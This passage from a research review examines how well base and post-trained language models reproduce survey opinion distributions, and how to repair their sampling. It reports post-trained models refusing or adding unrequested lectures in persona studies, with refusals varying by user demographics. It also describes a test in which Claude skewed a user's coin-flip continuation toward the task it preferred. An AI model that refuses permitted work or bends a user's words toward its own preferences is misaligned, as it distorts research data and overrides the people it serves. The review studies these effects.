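| Model | Sampled: total variation | Sampled: Wasserstein | Stated: total variation | Stated: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
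| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (post-trained) | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even spread over the options | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In all 21 comparisons, the base model's samples were closer to the survey than those of its post-trained version, by both distance measures. Santurkar and colleagues had noticed in 2023 that base models tended to match survey answers better.

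The base models were far from accurate, though. By total variation, they beat an even spread in 11 of 21 comparisons. Six of those were for Democrats and very liberal people, whose answers were the most lopsided and so the furthest from an even spread. For Republicans and very conservative people, all three base models did worse than an even spread. The larger Olmo base model beat it under two of the seven conditions and the smaller one under five, so size didn't help. The post-trained models never beat it by total variation, but they did in eight of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance.

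The post-trained models repeated themselves across answers despite the high temperature. Two answers to the same question shared an average of 14 to 24% of the pairs of neighboring words in their first 25 words, compared with 1.4 to 2% for the base models.

The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their size in the survey, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The researchers see this as a sign of stereotyping, but sharpening alone could produce the doubling. Suppose a base model gives the mayor 60% approval among Democrats and 40% among Republicans. Squaring the probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does, changes these to 69% and 31%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 38. If the two groups lean the same way, at 90% and 70%, squaring gives 99% and 84%, and the gap shrinks to 14 points. This might be one reason Ratto found that models exaggerated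 the differences between groups on some questions and erased them on others.

The ranking reversed when the researchers asked the models for percentages. The post-trained versions of Qwen3 and the larger Olmo stated more accurate distributions than their base versions, while the two smaller Olmo models were about equal. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, but it has no public base version to compare it with. Two of the base models stated distributions somewhat more accurate than an even spread, so they had evidently learned something about public opinion before post-training.

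The size of the effect is uncertain because the base and post-trained models had different prompts and the researchers excluded the base models' unusable answers, which were 13 to 21% of the total. But they also compared Qwen3 models of several sizes using the probabilities of the option letters instead of free text, and the base version did better at every size. The largest base model in that test was only slightly more accurate than an even spread across the options, perhaps because it favored certain positions in the list.

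### Which stage removes the variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its post-training. The model's developers had released a copy after every stage for two versions, Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The developers also released RL-Zero models, made by training the base model directly on rewards. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from mathematics and summaries to stories and contested topics. They used a program to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then measured the average distance between the answers to each prompt.

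The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Demonstrations | Preferences | Rewards | Variety left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss came from demonstrations, which counts against an explanation based only on rewards. A model that copies its demonstrations faithfully will still lose variety if they are very uniform, and Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other language models. Instruct started from the Think model trained on these demonstrations, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and typically regained about 40% of the lost variety. The researchers conclude that the choice of data matters as much as the method, but they can't fully separate the two because they compared existing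 models rather than training new ones on different data.

The RL-Zero models kept about all of the base model's variety in stories, even though Olmo's reward stage has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most of the rewards were for things like correct mathematics and working code, so they gave a model no reason to prefer one story or opinion to another, which the formula suggests is why the variety remained. The RL-Zero models' stories were also no better than the base model's. On a set of school math problems, where a right answer does earn a reward, the reward stage reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

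All these figures measure the variety of text, which a model can lose without changing the shares of opinions. Suppose a base model gives 100 differently worded answers about a mayor, 60 of them praise and 40 criticism. If a post-trained model uses one stock compliment 60% of the time and one stock insult 40% of the time, it has lost most of the variety but kept the shares. A model could also learn to praise the mayor in a hundred ways and never criticize, which would keep the variety but change the shares. Karouzos and colleagues found a hint of the first pattern on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Think lost 78% of the base model's variety there, yet its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, which was no longer true of Instruct's answers. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflected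 a range of opinions or incoherence.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variety depends on the task, because people want the same answer every time to a factual question but a range of answers when a model is supposed to represent a population. In the Olmo models, some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. An opinion poll has no correct answers, so this defense doesn't apply to a model that stops criticizing the mayor.

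### Models that don't fit the pattern

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that simulated respondents agree too much even when the method used has no post-training, which suggests that post-training is not the only cause. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people from after Taiwan's 2024 elections. For each person, they gave a model some demographic facts, 28 of the person's answers and the overall distribution of answers to 14 other questions, then had it predict the person's answers to those 14. They compared three post-trained models with a random forest, an ordinary statistical method that combines many decision trees, which they trained on other respondents' answers.

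The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions and the variance ratio, which is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers. A ratio below 1 means the predictions vary too little.

| Method | Correct (%) | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6 | – |
| Random forest | 58.3 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3 | 0.85 |
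| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6 | 0.67 |

The random forest was more accurate than the language models but lost more of the spread than two of them. Recording only the best guess for each person normally reduces the spread, because it leaves minority views within a group out of the predictions. Some of the lack of disagreement that Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found in ChatGPT's ratings may therefore come from the task rather than from post-training. Sampling from predicted probabilities would avoid this loss if the probabilities were right.

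Ku and colleagues also tried removing part of post-training with abliteration, an edit that disables the internal signal behind a model's refusals. The variance ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. These results are evidence that refusal training doesn't affect all models in the same way. They don't contradict the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues, because abliteration leaves almost everything else that post-training changed and so doesn't turn an assistant back into a base model.

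A variance ratio close to 1 doesn't show that the shares are right either. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 had ratios of 1.24 and 1.12, so their answers were more spread out than people's. The language models predicted individuals' answers correctly only 23% of the time on that question, compared with 56% for the random forest.

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), some of whom introduced silicon samples, compared six open models before and after post-training in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. They conclude that neither version is better for every purpose. Base models represent the distribution of their training text more faithfully, but can be harder to steer into a persona. Post-trained models follow instructions better, but may refuse to answer or add a lecture.

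This seems to conflict with the Pew results, where base models did better in every comparison, because the two teams treated unusable answers differently. Grief-Albert and colleagues discarded the base models' unusable answers before comparing the rest with the survey, while Lyman and colleagues also tested whether a model did the task at all.

Refusals can distort proportions as well as waste samples. Lyman and colleagues cite research finding that GPT-4's refusals depended on the user's demographic details and even on which sports team the user supported. Suppose 40% of a model's answers would be hostile to the mayor, and the model refuses to give half of those. Of every 100 attempts, 20 produce a hostile answer and 60 a favorable one, so 25% of the completed answers are hostile. Survey researchers call this nonresponse bias, and collecting more answers does not fix it.

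### One character, or just less randomness

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects one character, the Assistant. When a researcher asks a post-trained model to answer as a Republican, the result may be the Assistant's imitation of a Republican, whereas a base model could imitate Republicans directly. This would also explain why post-trained models state more accurate percentages, because a helpful assistant would try to answer a factual question about public opinion accurately.

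Marks and colleagues discuss one way such a character could form. A base model's predictions depend on what kind of person seems to be writing. Each training example makes the kinds of people who would have written it more likely and the others less likely, much as evidence does in Bayesian statistics. Suppose 60% of the residents a model can imitate dislike the mayor and the rest support the mayor. The critics write cheerfully 40% of the time and the supporters 80% of the time. After training on five cheerful replies about recipes and homework, the critics' weight falls from 60% to 4.5%, so the model's opinion of the mayor changes even though none of the replies mentioned the mayor. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not quite support treating all of post-training this way.

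The simpler alternative is that post-training reduces randomness in general, with no character involved. In the simplest case, it raises all of the base model's probabilities to the same power, as a low temperature does, and a higher temperature would reverse the effect. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 did not reverse it in the Pew experiment, but that may not have been high enough.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives a better reason to doubt uniform sharpening. When the researchers asked post-trained models to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of the calls returned the same one. For some prompts, that option led the next by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Sharpening leaves an exactly even split unchanged. If the base model had leaned 60/40, a lead of 0.405 nats, sharpening would need an exponent of about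 35 to reach 14 nats. By comparing base and post-trained models, the researchers traced the collapse to post-training. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to sample the percentages they state, describes the same collapse as worsening at every stage.

Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a harmless task for one result and a harmful task for the other. The message stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant help with poisoning a water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The team tried 50 versions with different tasks and varied which task went with heads. The post-trained model gave a much higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%.

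A general loss of randomness can't explain this, because it would favor heads or tails regardless of the task. The test also asked the model to continue the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. If the same happens with personas, a simulated Republican would lean toward the Assistant's opinions. But the test contrasted ordinary tasks with appalling ones, and the Assistant's preferences about tax policy may be much weaker.

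Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring how the log odds between two answers change for each group during post-training. Uniform sharpening multiplies the log odds by the same number for every group and question, so groups on opposite sides of 50% move further apart and an even split stays even. If all the personas instead speak through one Assistant, every group's log odds should also shift in the same direction, toward the answer the model gives without a persona. This shift would not be conclusive, because the reward formula also produces one whenever an opinion earns more reward, even if the model has no stable character. It would be stronger evidence if it appeared on subjects that post-training did not cover and matched the Assistant's general traits.

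Grief-Albert and colleagues propose checking whether models' answers for different groups pass through shared internal representations. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a direction in models' internal activity running from the Assistant toward other characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end seems to make it "forget" that it is an AI, so a related experiment would be to poll a model in that state. If the single-character explanation is right, the push should bring back some of the lost disagreement, whereas it should make little difference if post-training has removed randomness everywhere.

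Polling a post-trained model outside its usual chat format would be an easier test. Marks and colleagues report that the text a post-trained model produces this way often resembles a base model's. Without the markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a programming file and continued the file. A researcher could give a model the same interview transcript with and without those markers and compare both sets of answers with the base model's. So far, only the developers can make the full comparison for the most capable models, because they don't release the base versions.

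## Proportions a model can state but does not sample

A post-trained model will say that a fair coin lands heads half the time. But when researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flip a coin 200 times, each in a separate call, it gave the same side every time. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models also sampled survey opinions badly, but could often state the share of people holding each opinion fairly well. The cause is easier to find with coins, because there is no doubt that the model can state the right shares.

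The coin test comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, which compared six post-trained models. The table shows how often each model gave its more common side when it flipped once per call and when it wrote lists of 20 flips. The last column gives each model's most common answer when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

| Model | One flip per call (%) | Lists of 20 flips (%) | Favorite number (share of calls) |
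|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 54.5 | 42 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 50 | 73 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 55 | 47 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 50 | 53 (89%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5 | 50 | 42 (91%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.5 | 50 | 1 (33%) |

The size of the bias depends on the model, the task and the wording. Gemini 3 Flash flipped a coin almost fairly but chose 42 in 91% of calls when picking a number. With a different prompt, GPT-4o answered "heads" 85% of the time. Forbidding GPT-4o's favorite number didn't remove the bias, since the model then chose 37 in 52% of calls.

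The lists are closer to descriptions of a distribution than to samples from it, though they look like good sampling. GPT-4o put the items in almost the same order in every list, which independent draws would not do, and its coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one item, the bias returned in full. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with long lists of random numbers. Even when a whole list had roughly the right shares, the numbers at the start of different lists, taken together, did not.

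Gu and colleagues also showed how such a bias can cause harm. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request. If the choice were truly random, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who had observed the Gemini models' choices and targeted the server they inspected least would succeed 96.6 to 99.9% of the time.

### Where the failure lies

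To flip a fair coin, a model only has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities, because a separate program randomly draws the token. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning beforehand, and examined the probability of each digit. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B gave every digit a probability between about 5% and 14%. The post-trained versions gave a single digit a probability of 66% and 69%, respectively.

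*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured how far Olmo 2's samples were from five target distributions, such as 70/30, at different stages of post-training. The average total variation distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on demonstrations, 0.41 after preferences and 0.44 after rewards. Further training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on large amounts of code was about as accurate as its base model (0.17 and 0.20), while the version trained to follow instructions had a distance of 0.54.

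The three base models tested were also unreliable, and all were off by at least 0.30 on the two targets with five unequal options. This is not strong evidence against the proportion claim, because the task is different. A base model can learn that 70% of posts praise the mayor by reading the posts, but to follow a request for a 70/30 split, it has to turn two numbers in a prompt into probabilities, and ordinary text contains few examples of that.

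Reasoning step by step did not solve the problem in a test of GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to choose a random number between 0 and 1 and then pick the option whose range contained it. For a 70/30 split, any number below 0.7 meant the first option. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it picked the first option every time.

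The method worked when Gu and colleagues put a truly random number in the prompt. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters chose digits in proportions that a statistical test could not distinguish from equal ones, and those with at least 8 billion could also draw from a bell curve. These models understood the target and could carry out the procedure, and had lacked only an unbiased random number. Letting Gemini models run code was less reliable at first, because they usually wrote programs that did not set a new starting point for the random numbers, and the test system returned the same result each time. Telling them to use the current time as the starting point helped, though only the stronger models consistently did so.

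### Stated and sampled opinions

With opinions, a model may also be wrong about what share of people hold each one. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, therefore used real survey answers to compare the shares models state with the shares in their samples. They took 100 questions from American surveys and 100 from international ones, and asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. They asked five post-trained models to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or women.

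The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. In the middle column, the model wrote 30 answers in one reply.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

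An even spread over the options scored 0.363, so the stated percentages contained information about the groups. The token probabilities did worse than an even spread in all three models for which the team could read them. The difference between the first two columns is less clear, because even a perfect sampler would have scored 0.115 with only 30 answers.

Much of GPT-4's error came from token probabilities that were too sharp, meaning too concentrated on the likeliest answers. Adjusting the temperature used to read them cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273, not far from the 0.229 for its stated percentages, so the probabilities still contained a good deal of information about how opinion was divided. The same adjustment only cut Llama 3's distance from 0.495 to 0.469, so general sharpening can't explain the gap in every model.

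Stating shares more accurately than it samples them is also a low standard for a model. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for the American survey questions and the books. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The team points out that nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about other people's opinions.

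Liu and colleagues compared stated percentages with token probabilities using the World Values Survey. The two disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of questions, but neither was clearly better at identifying the answer people gave most often. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, the token probabilities got 0.75 to 0.81 and the stated percentages 0.77 to 0.81.

The stated percentages were better mainly because they were less concentrated. Liu and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy, the entropy of a distribution divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. It is 0 when one option has the entire share and 1 when all options have equal shares. The figures below are averages for models without a persona prompt, and the examples show four-option questions with about the same entropy.

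| Source of the answers | Normalized entropy | Example with similar entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.77 | 55 / 30 / 10 / 5 |
| Stated percentages, three models | 0.83–0.87 | 45 / 30 / 20 / 5 |
| Token probabilities, lowest of the three models | 0.17 | 94 / 6 / 0 / 0 |
| Token probabilities, highest of the three models | 0.51 | 50 / 50 / 0 / 0 |

The stated percentages were therefore somewhat too even, and the token probabilities far too concentrated. The excess evenness helps explain why Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions for one Olmo model. An even spread would have an alignment score of 0.863 for Mongolia, 0.800 for the United States and 0.750 for Myanmar. The model's stated percentages scored 0.888, 0.892 and 0.767. They improved on an even spread by 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.092 for the United States, so they contained much more information about American opinion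 than Mongolian opinion, even though the two scores are almost equal.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of a model's stated percentages and its token probabilities. They choose the weight so that the likeliest answer in the average is usually the one with the highest token probability. This moved Mongolia from second place to tenth for the Olmo model. Averaged over six models and three sets of survey questions, the likeliest answers matched 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, but the distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Researchers calculate the weighted average outside the model, so a model sampled in the ordinary way would still answer according to its token probabilities.

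### Drawing the answer outside the model

If a model can state the proportions of different answers but doesn't sample in those proportions, a program can do the sampling. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for this called verbalized sampling. The model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model writes "praise, 60%; criticism, 40%", about 60 of 100 draws will be praise.

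*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this on 100 Pew questions with five options each. When GPT-4o answered every question once as each of 100 personas, the distance between its combined answers and the survey results was 0.46. Replacing these general personas with ones based on the people who had answered each question made no significant difference (0.48), so a poor choice of personas did not cause the gap. Verbalized sampling reduced the distance to 0.23, and asking for the percentages reduced it to 0.22.

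The researchers also checked whether sampling failed because GPT-4o lacked information about some questions. Its error in describing the answers to a question barely correlated with its error in sampling them. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were closer to the survey (an error of 0.34) than the personas' answers were (0.49).

When a program draws simulated people's answers from percentages the model states, it can lose the correlations between answers. Suppose half of a town likes the mayor, half likes the new bus lane, and 40% like both. A program that draws the two answers separately gets both percentages right, but only about 25% of its simulated residents like both. To avoid this, the model would have to state how common each combination of answers is, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of questions.

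For studies that need an answer from each persona, the researchers varied the prompt by shuffling the order of the options, phrasing the question in three ways and moving the persona's description around. This reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey from 0.46 to 0.36, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Shuffling, rephrasing and moving the text did more than push the answers toward an even spread, the effect Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they randomized the order of options. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also followed the real gaps more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Still, there is no particular reason why the share of wordings that lead a model to praise the mayor should equal the share of people who do.

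### Training a model to sample

*Sample What You Say* puts the target shares in the prompt and trains the model to match them. If the prompt specifies that 60% of people choose one answer and the model still produces the wrong shares, the cause can't be that it lacks that information. The paper mainly uses a small post-trained model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. When asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 68%.

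The training uses rewards, but an individual answer can't be right or wrong when the goal is a 60/40 split. Nor can a researcher simply give a whole group of answers one score for how well it matches the target. This type of training compares the answers within a group, so if all of them get the same reward, the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore reward each answer according to how rare it is in the group:

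reward = 2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other samples).

Suppose the target is 60% praise and 40% criticism, and 50 of 64 samples praise the mayor. For each praising sample, 49 of the other 63 (78%) also praise, so its reward is 2 × (0.60 − 0.78), or −0.36. For each critical sample, 13 of the other 63 (21%) are critical, so its reward is about 0.39. Training then makes criticism more likely until the shares are close to the target.

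After training, the probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 68% to 4%. The researchers also trained the model on prompts that gave the shares of colored balls in an urn or the percentages from an international opinion survey. They measured the error as the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. On new prompts of both kinds, training removed 80 to 92% of this error. On a task left out of training, sampling groups' stated book preferences, it removed 61 to 72%. Training also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 2.1 percentage points.

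In these tests, therefore, the model mostly lacked the ability to turn known shares into matching probabilities, and it could learn to do this. Verbalized sampling had helped this small model much less than it helped GPT-4o. Drawing outside the model only works if the model can state the shares correctly, and on a separate set of mathematical distributions, the probabilities it wrote down were badly wrong, with a median distance of 0.71.

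The researchers also removed the shares from the prompts, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. Training still reduced the error by 56 to 69%. For the opinion questions, the model must have relied partly on information it had already learned about countries, some of which may have come from the survey percentages in its training prompts.

### Training on people's answers

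Other repairs try to supply knowledge as well, most simply by adding real survey results to the prompt. Meister and colleagues showed models a group's answers to the five most similar questions, which improved the predictions of every model except GPT-3.5. With only a persona prompt, an average of 13% of simulated Democrats said they were very unlikely to read a given book, compared with 33% of real Democrats. The five examples made this gap much smaller, so at least part of the error came from inaccurate estimates of the group's views.

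Fine-tuning can use far more survey data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* trained models on 3,229 Pew questions. Each prompt named a group, such as people living in the South, and training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the group's answers and the model's probabilities for the option letters. This changes the probabilities the model samples from, so answers can be sampled directly from the model without a separate program to draw them.

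The researchers tested the models on about 500 Pew questions left out of training and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the answers of 22 groups. "Best prompt" is the most accurate of the four prompting methods they tried.

| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
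|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Spreading answers evenly across the options scored 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, and the smallest model barely beat that before fine-tuning. A fresh sample of real respondents would score 0.031 and 0.033, because answers vary between samples of people. Fine-tuning closed 41 to 50% of the gap between the best prompt's score and this limit. The paper also reports improvements for groups not in the training data.

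The results on new questions rule out simple memorization of the training answers, but they don't show how much of the gain came from learning about the groups. A model that learned only that survey answers are usually spread over several options would also improve on new questions. Adjusting the original models' temperature, as was done to help GPT-4, and then comparing them with the fine-tuned models would separate the two effects.

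Similar training seems to work across countries. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) fine-tuned models to match countries' answers to international surveys. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models generalized to questions and countries not in the training data.

Choi and colleagues tried to predict survey answers using very little human data. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They treated 74 of these people as a pilot survey and tried to predict how the other 1,392 answered, given those people's demographic details and attitudes. Both groups answered the same questions, so the results don't show whether a pilot helps predict answers to questions it didn't include.

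One method was to fine-tune Qwen3 8B on the pilot. The team scored each person by how much more accurate they rated true claims than false ones, then compared the spread of these scores in the real and simulated data. The Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated scores was 0.17 for the best fine-tuned model, compared with 0.23 to 0.72 for prompting methods without fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model chose among fixed answer categories, while a version that wrote its answers as text scored 0.63. Each version was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

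The best model was much weaker on individuals and on one political group. Its predicted scores correlated only 0.37 with people's real scores. Choi and colleagues also measured how well it reproduced the links between people's traits and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, although the figure for conservatives is very uncertain. If the pilot had the same share of conservatives as the rest of the sample, it included only about 11 of them.

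The team's other method corrected the average of a simulation. Suppose 60% of the people in a pilot approve of the mayor, and the model predicts 70% for them and 72% for everyone else. In its simplest form, the correction adds the predicted two-point difference to the pilot's real figure, giving 62%. Choi and colleagues reduced the predicted difference when the model's predictions for the pilot were poor. Before the correction, their four prompting methods gave the false claims average ratings between 1.77 and 2.06 on a four-point scale. Afterward, all four gave 2.11 or 2.12, while the true average was 2.04. This agreement suggests that the 74 real people, rather than the models, determined nearly all of the result. The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the pilot alone, so we can't tell whether the simulations added anything to it.

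### What a repaired model shows about its training text

Supplying a random number, drawing answers outside the model and varying the wording don't require survey data, except to check the results. Training a model to sample requires target shares, which can be invented, as with the urns. Showing the model similar survey results, fine-tuning it on surveys and calibrating it with a pilot survey all require answers from real people.

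A model whose samples match the shares it states can still be a poor guide to its training text. In the town described earlier, 60% of residents approve of the mayor but only 12% of posts are favorable. If the training text also includes a newspaper report of a poll, the model may correctly state that 60% approve, and after the repair 60% of its samples will praise the mayor. This would show that the model had learned the town's opinion, as the acquisition claim predicts, but its samples would no longer match the proportions in the posts.

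Fine-tuning on surveys goes further by training the model to correct for the difference between people who write and people who don't. If online posts are consistently angrier than survey answers, the model can learn to give answers less angry than the posts it was trained on. It may then predict the public's views on new questions well because it no longer reproduces the proportions in its original text. Those predictions must still depend partly on that text, but we can't tell how much from their match with survey results alone.

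An experiment could test whether the repair preserves the proportions of opinion in the training text. A researcher would train one copy of a model on posts that are 90% favorable to an invented mayor and another on posts that are 50% favorable, then fine-tune both on the same surveys about other subjects. The repair has preserved the proportions if the copies' samples about the mayor still split 90/10 and 50/50, and has erased them if both copies give the same answer. The studies of repairs can't distinguish these outcomes because they all started from already trained models and left the original training text unchanged.
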